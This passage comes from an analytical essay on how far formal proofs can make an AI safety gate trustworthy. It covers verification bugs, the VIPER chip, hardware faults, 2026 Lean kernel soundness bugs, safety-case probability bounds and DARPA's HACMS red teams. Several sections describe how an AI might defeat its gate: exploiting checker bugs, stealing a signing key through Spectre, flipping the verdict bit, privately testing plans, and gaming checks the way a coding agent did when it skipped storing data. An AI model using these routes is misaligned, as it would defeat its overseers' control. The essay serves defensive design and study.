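Most of the 11 shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about how the network, disk or memory behaves. Chapar's algorithms depended on a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or repeat messages. If an old message arrived twice, a user could see a reply without the request that had prompted it. In Verdi, a function generated from verified code crashed when one copy had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover how much memory the function would need, and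 the function called itself once for each missing request until the computer ran out of memory for those calls.

The faulty interfaces typically had only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny part of what the systems relied on. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no shim-layer bugs. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit that detected 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. They did not look for faults in the operating systems or the hardware, so the study does not measure how often those fail.

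### What "proved" meant for a chip

Britain's Ministry of Defence designed the VIPER microprocessor for safety-critical uses such as aircraft and nuclear power plants. Its designers described it at several levels of detail so that people could prove that each level matched the one above. Avra Cohn did much of the proof work at Cambridge. Her 1989 paper, *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, describes how much of that work was complete, and the table is based on it.

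| Description of VIPER | Evidence that it matches the top level |
|---|---|
| Top level: what each instruction does to the memory and registers | — |
| Major states: each instruction as a sequence of events | Complete proof |
| Blocks: the arithmetic unit, the instruction decoder and their connections | Unfinished proof |
| Logic gates | Checks by a special simulation method, but no formal proof |

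Both descriptions in the complete proof used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, and the proof never worked out what that expression meant. It would therefore have succeeded even if the unit added numbers wrongly. The top-level description also omitted what happens when an operator resets the chip, so no proof based on it could show that VIPER resets properly.

One advertisement nevertheless offered "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". Cohn allowed that this might be loose wording, since nobody can prove anything about a physical chip. Another advertisement said that the gate-level design "has been proven to conform" to the specification. Cohn wrote that this could be called false, and warned that buyers who took such statements as assurance against design failure could cause a catastrophe. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, thought the controversy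 revealed a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. The disagreement was real, but buyers could have avoided most of the confusion by asking which two descriptions the proof connected.

The verification work found errors in the top two descriptions, but the finished chips didn't have them. The manufacturers had apparently worked from different documents and were already building chips when the Cambridge work began. A correct proof about those descriptions would therefore have been weak evidence about the chips. Cohn also mistakenly swapped the names of two lines when she turned the block diagram into formulas. She derived plausible results from the faulty version and found the error only later, through an unsystematic inspection.

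Cohn guessed that abstract proofs of this kind contributed relatively little to the reliability of real systems at the time. She wanted the research to continue, with designers, verifiers and manufacturers all working from the same formal description. For software, the proofs about seL4's machine code partly achieve this, because they are about the same binary that the computer runs.

### How physical machines depart from their models

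A proof down to the logic gates would still leave out some of what the finished hardware does.

In the abstract machine, reading memory changes nothing. A real memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge, and its cells are packed so tightly that repeatedly reading one row can disturb the charge in the next row and flip a bit. An attacker can use this to change data that their program has no permission to write. Radiation can also flip bits at random.

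Processors also do work that the abstract machine leaves out. When a program reaches a test such as x > L, the processor may guess the result and carry on while it waits for the values. If the guess was wrong, it discards the work, so the program's answer is still right. But the discarded work may have moved data into the cache, a small fast memory, and another program can detect this by timing its own reads. The security flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which became public in 2018, let attackers read secrets this way. They wouldn't change the pump's dose, but they could expose a secret key. If an AI's gate used such a key to sign approved actions, an AI that learned the key could sign actions the gate hadn't approved.

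Some processors calculate wrongly. A small manufacturing defect or years of wear can make one part of a chip give a wrong result for particular inputs without raising an error. The rest of the chip works normally, so a short test is unlikely to find the fault.

Redundancy helps against random faults, but much less against faults with a shared cause. Suppose three processors run the same proof check and the gate follows the majority. If each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error in any hour, the chance that at least two err in the same hour is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 in a trillion. But if one error in a hundred has a cause that affects all three processors, such as a flaw in their shared design, the gate fails about once in a hundred million hours, more than 3,000 times as often as it would if all errors were independent. Making each processor more reliable would hardly help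 unless it also removed the shared causes.

A proof about a redundant system needs an assumption about how many parts can fail at once, which aircraft designers call the maximum fault assumption. Abramson and Pike (2011) point out in *When Formal Systems Kill* that this assumption is only probable, so the system's correctness is only probable too, even with a proof that it follows from the assumption.

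Redundancy also adds parts that can fail. A later version of VIPER ran in pairs, with built-in comparators to detect errors. When the designers checked its circuits in 1989, their analysis tool could handle everything except the comparators, which had too many inputs.

### Faults in checkers and verified libraries in 2026

The software that checks proofs has also had serious faults. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs in its kernel that could make it accept a proof of any statement. According to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit that bug, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and the bug did not affect Lean's recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs.

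The other bug got past that procedure as well. On 25 July a public repository appeared with a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did Nanoda, a separately written checker. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) uses the same fault to prove that 0 = 1.

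The kernel compared expressions partly by their hashes, which are short numbers computed from the expressions. The forger engineered two different expressions with the same hash and put them in the proof. The kernel then treated a value of one type as a value of another, which allowed the forger to derive a contradiction. Lean's developers had a fix on the day they received the report, three days after the repository appeared.

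Brossard concluded from the episode that a second checker was not enough against this flaw. According to Lean's more precise account, Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but the forged proof also exploited an unrelated bug in Nanoda. So someone who knows a bug in each checker can write a single forged proof that all of them accept, even if the checkers have no bug in common.

Other faults affected the software around the checkers.

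- The buffer overflow described in kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* came from wrap-around arithmetic. Lean's runtime added 24 to a requested size close to the largest possible number, so the total wrapped round to 23 bytes. A file of only 156 bytes could trigger it. Lean fixed this in April. The same tests also crashed the verified compression program through its archive reader, which had no proofs.
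- The fake proof of Fermat's theorem that Ilunga reported relied on two versions of one text-cutting function. When asked for a piece from an impossibly distant position, the mathematical definition returned nothing, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Anyone who asked Lean to list the proof's assumptions would have seen an extra one, which said to trust the compiler.
- TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced check in a program that many verification tools use to settle formulas automatically. It could invalidate proofs about some cryptographic software.

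*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order mistake that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, among them a wrong constant and a false proof.

In February, Cryspen replied to an early version of these findings that "no bugs have been found in the verified code", according to Symbolic Software (2026), Kobeissi's company. That can be true even if Kobeissi is right about the four, because a wrong constant in a specification need not appear in the code that people run. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* acknowledges that not all of libcrux is verified. But a user who hears only that a library is "formally verified" can't tell which parts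 were verified, and Kobeissi's main complaint is that this boundary was unclear.

### When the author of the proof is trying to cheat

The good records of seL4 and CompCert come from people who wanted their proofs to be correct. Researchers have found about one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof checker now called Rocq. Its developers note whether a user could trigger each bug by accident, which is what matters for an honest author. For example, someone trying to verify a compiler would not trigger by mistake a bug that requires two different expressions with the same hash.

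The AI supplies the candidate proof p, and if its training rewards it for getting actions approved, a bug in Check is as useful to it as a valid proof. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, commented on the Collatz forgery that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (quoted by Brossard). A bug that honest authors would run into once in a thousand years might then affect the first proof the AI submits.

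Several precautions would make this harder. The AI could submit its proof as a plain file, so that none of its code runs alongside the checker. Lean's summary of the year's kernel fixes shows that this stops only some of the attacks. The gate could also require that several checkers accept the proof, all with source code the AI has never seen. The gate should also run on a separate computer, because an AI that shares its memory chips might be able to flip the bit that holds the verdict.

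Designers can test these defences before they rely on them, by rewarding the most capable models available for getting the checkers to accept 0 = 1. A success would reveal a bug to fix, and a long run of failures would be decent evidence that the checkers are sound enough. This test is much easier to judge than one for the other two premises, because nobody will dispute that 0 = 1 is false.

### Whether the trusted base shrinks or only moves

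Defenders of verification can reply that people can model each newly discovered gap and prove something about it, as they have often done. In 2009 seL4's developers assumed the compiler was correct, and they later replaced this assumption with a proof about the compiler's output. They had also verified an earlier version of the boot code. In September 2026 researchers released a proof about xv6, a small teaching operating system, that does not assume the compiler is correct. Its model of the machine includes eight processor cores and a disk controller with direct memory access.

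Each such proof requires us to trust something new. The proof about seL4's machine code relies on automatic tools, and the developers admit that two of them provide less assurance than their main proof checker. The xv6 proof relies on its model of the processors and devices. If the model leaves out a way the disk controller can write to memory, the theorem may not hold for a real computer, as happened with CompCert's PowerPC model.

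Moving trust from a compiler to a model of the processor's instructions is usually an improvement. A compiler is a huge program that changes all the time, while the model is smaller and changes slowly. Thousands of projects can use the same model, so an error found in one project gets fixed for all of them. In seL4, about 1,540 lines of assembly and boot code still need human review, and reviewers can concentrate on those. As seL4's developers say, a full list of assumptions reduces the work of trusting a system.

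This process ends at the physical chip, as Fetzer argued. The remaining uncertainty is how often a chip of this kind goes wrong. Manufacturers can measure that rate, and designers can reduce the risk by adding more chips.

Some gaps are also impractical to close. Timing, for example, depends on nearly everything a processor does, and manufacturers keep many of those details secret. A designer can avoid the problem by using a simple processor without speculative execution, but it will be slow. That may be acceptable for a gate that only checks proofs.

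### Compared with the other two premises

The studies of verified software found more faults in the unverified code and tools around it than in the specifications. Fonseca and colleagues found 14 bugs in the shim layers and tools and 2 in specifications, and Kobeissi found 9 vulnerabilities in unverified code and 4 in specifications and proofs. These counts partly reflect where people looked. They also come from fields where experts know fairly precisely what they want, such as identical copies of a database. Nobody has a comparable count of errors in an AI's definition of harm, and AI models had a noticeable error rate even when translating textbook mathematics into Lean.

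The failures also differ in how people find and fix them. A miscompiled program gives a different output from the others, a server crashes, or a checker accepts an obvious falsehood. Someone then traces the fault to a line of code and corrects it, in Lean's case within days. The crew at Thule couldn't have corrected their mistake this way, because every computer there could have been working perfectly when the moon rose. A clause missing from the definition of Safe may also produce no error message.

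For a logic-based AI that isn't attacking its own gate, the machine premise is therefore the most believable of the three. Engineers have good methods for supporting it, and most known failures were in parts they could have tested or verified. If the AI does attack the gate, past failure rates are a poor predictor of future ones, and the premise is only as believable as the defences that have survived attacks by models at least as capable as the AI.

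## How much confidence a proof adds

Fetzer accepted in 1990 that a proof is evidence about how a program will perform. Ralph Johnson replied, in a thread Fetzer had started, that proofs make software more reliable but don't help anyone measure its reliability. People who must decide whether to switch on a dangerous machine need at least a rough estimate of that reliability, which a proof alone doesn't provide.

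Engineers usually set out the reasoning behind such a decision in a safety case, a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough. A theorem about the code is one piece of that evidence, alongside test results, hardware failure rates and experts' opinions of the specification. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing safety cases, treats the whole argument as an approximation to a valid proof. Its users look for reasons each step might be wrong and add up the doubts that remain.

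### Adding up the doubts

If the specification, world and machine premises are all true, the gated agent does no harm. Harm therefore requires at least one of them to be false. Let S, W and M be the events that the specification, world and machine premises fail, and count a faulty proof checker under M. Then

```
P(harm) ≤ P(S or W or M) ≤ P(S) + P(W) + P(M)
```

The first step holds because harm occurs only when some premise fails. The second holds because the sum counts each case of failure at least once, and twice if two premises fail together. Neither step assumes that the failures are independent. In general, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Patrick Suppes proved this in 1966, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) presents the result.

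The figures in this table are invented, since nobody has measured them for any AI.

| | Specification fails | World model fails | Machine fails | Harm is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1% | 2% | 0.01% | 3.01% |
| Hardware ten times better | 1% | 2% | 0.001% | 3.001% |
| Perfect hardware | 1% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Half the doubt about the world | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 2.01% |

Even perfect hardware would lower the total by only 0.01 percentage points. The designers would do far more good by spending the money on better sensors or on people who look for omissions in the definition of Safe.

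The true risk may be below the bound. If the three failures were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 2.99%, and if they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 2%. The risk may also be lower because a false premise doesn't always cause harm. But designers can't assume a lower risk without evidence, because the sum can equal the true risk when the proof needs every premise.

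The table also leaves out the term that the program proof removed, which is the chance that the unverified code executes actions without a valid proof of safety. If that chance were 10%, the starting bound would be 13.01%. The program proof removes nearly all of the 10%, which is a large improvement, but it doesn't reduce the other 3.01 percentage points.

Small doubts add up when an argument has many premises. The world premise stands for every sentence that the agent's proofs rely on, and 200 sentences, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of error, would account for the whole 2%. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to the claim that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the conclusion of a fragment of the argument with only seven components, they needed 99.3% confidence in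 each component, because 5% doubt divided among seven leaves about 0.7% for each. They thought this would be very hard to reach for judgements about the future, and harder still for the whole argument.

Barrett and colleagues noted that separate arguments for the same claim might increase confidence in it. Suppose the agent could prove that a bed is empty from either of two sensor readings, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. The doubt is at most 2%, or 0.04% if the sensors fail independently. So a designer can safely add premises as backups, but each extra premise the proof needs makes the conclusion less certain.

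### The chance that the argument is wrong

Someone might hope to push all these figures down to one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why estimates that small deserve suspicion. Let X be a catastrophe and A the event that an expert's argument about it is sound. Then

```
P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A)  +  P(X | not A) × P(not A)
```

An expert who reports a risk of one in a billion has estimated only P(X | A), the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it does. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

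A safety proof is the extreme case because it makes P(X | A) zero. The whole risk is then the chance that the argument fails multiplied by the chance of harm if it fails. Setting that chance of harm to 1 gives the 3.01% bound.

Ord and colleagues tested their idea on particle colliders, which some people feared might create a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. One influential analysis put this risk at under two in a billion for each year that an American collider ran. The analysis took about 30 steps, and even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. It did contain a flaw, because it used the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety, when people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark, who later co-wrote *Provably safe systems*, and Nick Bostrom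 noticed the flaw. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the collider was probably safe, although the original argument hadn't shown that.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of much smaller probabilities, under 10⁻⁴⁰, for a black-hole disaster at a later collider. Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. Mangano's published analysis with Steven Giddings is more persuasive than the number because it contains several arguments. The first is that any black holes would evaporate at once. The last is that even if they didn't, they would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth, judging by the observed ages of very dense stars.

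Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. A proof checker protects very well against errors of calculation, which are common. Roughly 11% of the statistical results in one sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, mostly through rounding and copying. But a checker doesn't protect against errors in the model. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a bomb test to release 4 to 8 megatons of energy, but it released 15. They understood the physics, but their model ignored the reactions of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy, so their prediction would have been wrong even with flawless arithmetic.

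Ord and colleagues point out that this reasoning also applies to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take the report's risk estimate of one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10% chance that the risk is one in a million still gives an overall risk of about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

### A channel that might be perfect

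Engineers often protect against mistakes by building two different systems for the same job. The chance that both fail together is usually higher than the product of their failure rates, so for two systems that each fail once in a thousand times, it is usually higher than one in a million. This is because some situations are harder than others, and a situation that causes one system to fail is more likely to cause the other to fail.

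In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a special case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. Littlewood had helped assess Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and regulators required it to fail no more than once in a thousand demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that someone might reasonably claim it has no design faults.

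Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby describe B as "possibly perfect", where perfect means that there is no demand on which it would fail. They don't ask how often B fails. They use the probability that B is imperfect, and reason as follows:

1. The pair fails only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
3. Whether B has a flaw is a fixed fact about B, the same for every demand. So it doesn't alter the chance that A fails on a randomly chosen demand.
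4. The chance that the pair fails is therefore at most pA × pB, where pA is A's failure rate and pB is the probability that B is imperfect.

If A fails once in a thousand demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect (pB), the pair fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Proving B correct is a good reason to lower pB, so the proof has a measurable effect on this bound. Littlewood and Rushby thought pB values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 were credible for simple, carefully examined software.

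The result has conditions. A valid proof doesn't by itself make B perfect, because B must avoid every dangerous failure, including any that its specification forgot. People also don't know pA and pB exactly, and the same worry can affect both estimates. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood the reactor, the designers of B may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that some common cause defeats both systems:

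```
P(pair fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB
```

With C at one in 100,000, the total is about two in 100,000. If more proofs cut B's chance of being imperfect from 1% to 0.01%, the total would fall only to about one in 100,000, because C would not change. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never claim a figure below one in 100,000 for common causes.

An Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in 2005 gives an example of a common cause. Two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel pumps gave correct commands but couldn't transmit them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could raise an alarm, but a requirement made the warning system ignore this second channel unless both pumping computers had failed, and by the system's rules they had not.

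### How software became reliable without proof

Most programs have no proof, and most of them work well enough. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) admitted that researchers had not expected this twenty years earlier. Professionally written programs had between one and ten errors per thousand lines, and people had predicted disasters in hospitals, aircraft and power stations. Yet MacKenzie had attributed several thousand deaths to dependence on computers, and only about ten of them to software errors.

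Hoare credited ordinary engineering for software's reliability. Experienced designers reviewed each stage of a project before the next began. Managers used failed tests to correct the way their teams worked, as well as the code. Programmers removed errors that customers reported, and they over-engineered their systems. In telephone exchanges, for example, auditing programs checked the system's tables while it ran and reset any suspicious entry, which raised the time between crashes from hours to months. Proof contributed little directly, though research on it had improved programming languages.

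He also explains why a system can work despite the errors that nobody fixed. If users of a large, mature system report a hundred new errors a year, and each would recur only once in 5,000 years, the system must contain about half a million errors. It still works because people use even general-purpose programs in "highly stereotyped ways". Errors on the common paths show up early, and almost nobody reaches the others.

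In Ord and colleagues' terms, these programs were unsound arguments with a tiny P(X | not A). They had flaws, but the flaws hardly ever mattered. This is good evidence that unproved software can be safe. That safety depends, however, on users keeping to the common paths, and an attacker deliberately leaves them.

### Red teams against partly verified aircraft

The American military research agency DARPA tested verified software against attackers in a programme called HACMS, which began in 2012. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes trials on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A red team of professional hackers had six weeks for each attack and access to all the documents and source code. The table covers the quadcopter trials.

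| Stage | What the red team could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | Remote access | Took control of the quadcopter in flight |
| After the first phase | Remote access | Could not break in |
| After the second phase | Also full control of an unverified part of one onboard computer | Destroyed the camera software there, but could not affect the flight |

In the second phase, the verified seL4 kernel separated the camera software from the software needed to fly. The helicopter passed the same kind of test. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the red team later attacked it in the air with two test pilots on board, who noticed no difference in how it flew.

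The same page states that nobody has successfully hacked the system to this day. The red team's own account, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the programme with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but reports that vulnerabilities remained in the final vehicles. One aircraft could leave the area that a "geofence" was supposed to keep it in. The red team could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because the model of how quickly it could slow down was poor, the same mistake as in the example of the car on the wet road. Other weaknesses came from radio communications, much of which the programme had left out of scope, and from people who used verification tools without understanding what the tools guaranteed.

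Draper Laboratory doesn't list a false theorem among these problems. The attackers got through where the specification or the model was wrong, or where there was no proof, so the trials support the idea that proofs work where they apply. They don't show how much of the improvement came from proof, though. The engineers had rewritten about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines, used languages that prevent common memory errors, made the vehicle reject messages without valid credentials, and divided its software into compartments. Nobody attacked a vehicle with all those changes but no proofs. The programme also assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded physical attacks.

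The success has encouraged larger claims. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* reports that formal methods remove the need for debugging because they prove "the absence of bugs". The ground vehicle that misjudged its brakes is a good reason to ask which kinds of bugs a proof rules out.

### When the agent searches for a gap

Safety engineers traditionally plan for random, independent failures. As Fisher and colleagues point out, security engineers have to plan for an informed adversary who can trigger a system's failures. A capable AI agent can resemble this adversary even if it doesn't intend harm, because it searches many plans for one that achieves its goal and passes the checks.

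Suppose one of the gate's premises is false, so the gate passes one harmful plan in 10,000. The table shows what happens as the agent tries more harmful plans, if each has the same independent chance of passing.

| Harmful plans tried | Expected number that pass | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | Almost certain |

Real errors would be correlated. If the definition of Safe omits kidney damage, every plan whose only harm is to the kidneys will pass, while a million variations on some other harm may all fail. The average of 100 is therefore a poor guide to any particular agent, which may find nothing for a long time, then find one gap and use it repeatedly.

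The agent may also prefer the harmful plans that pass the check. Harmful shortcuts often take fewer resources or less time than honest work, as with the coding agent that sped up a database by not storing the data. If 100 harmful plans and 1,000 harmless ones pass, a random choice would be harmful about 9% of the time. An agent that picks the plan with the best score could choose a harmful one every time.

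Search also undermines Littlewood and Rushby's multiplication. Let A be the AI's tendency to propose harmless actions, and B the gate. If the AI proposes something harmful once in a thousand times and the gate has a 1% chance of being imperfect, multiplying the two gives a bound of one in 100,000. But the third step of the derivation assumes that A fails equally often whether or not B is imperfect. An AI that learns which proposals get approved will propose more of whatever an imperfect gate lets through. In the worst case, A fails every time the gate is imperfect, and the bound rises to one in 100.

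The sum of the premises' failure probabilities still holds, because it already assumes that any false premise leads to harm, but people should estimate those probabilities differently. Tests on a few thousand ordinary actions could justify a 1% estimate of the chance that the definition of Safe fails for ordinary actions. They provide much less evidence about the strangest action that satisfies the definition. A strong search may well find that action, just as Hoare's half a million harmless errors would cause harm if something were searching for them.

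The best reply is that designers can restrict the search. An agent that chooses among 1,000 possible drug schedules can't try a million harmful plans. If one harmful plan in 10,000 wrongly passes the check, the expected number of harmful schedules that pass is at most 0.1. People could even examine all 1,000 schedules themselves. Designers can also make the system fall back on a safe action whenever there is doubt. The HACMS engineers tried to do this with the geofence, which overrides other commands to keep an aircraft in its area.

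Rejections are also useful. An agent that submits harmful plans at random will get about one in 10,000 through. If people shut it down at the first refusal, it can't keep trying, so its chance of ever getting a harmful plan through is one in 10,000.

This works less well in practice than in theory. A gate also refuses many harmless plans because the agent found no proof for them, and operators who face constant false alarms tend to relax the rules. Littlewood and Rushby suspected that the A340's designers had silenced the independent fuel alarm for this reason. An agent with its own copy of the checker can also test plans privately and submit only one that it knows will pass. This is another reason to keep the checker's code away from the agent, and designers would also have to limit how much computing it can do before each proposal.

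The HACMS trials give some support to the case for narrow tasks. Skilled attackers who knew the source code spent six weeks trying to escape a compartment whose boundaries engineers had precisely specified and verified, and they failed. They did find ways to make the vehicle cross a geofence and hit obstacles, where the requirement involved the physical world. Current AI models can search much more than people can in six weeks, so the failure to escape the compartment would be stronger evidence if such models had also tried and failed.
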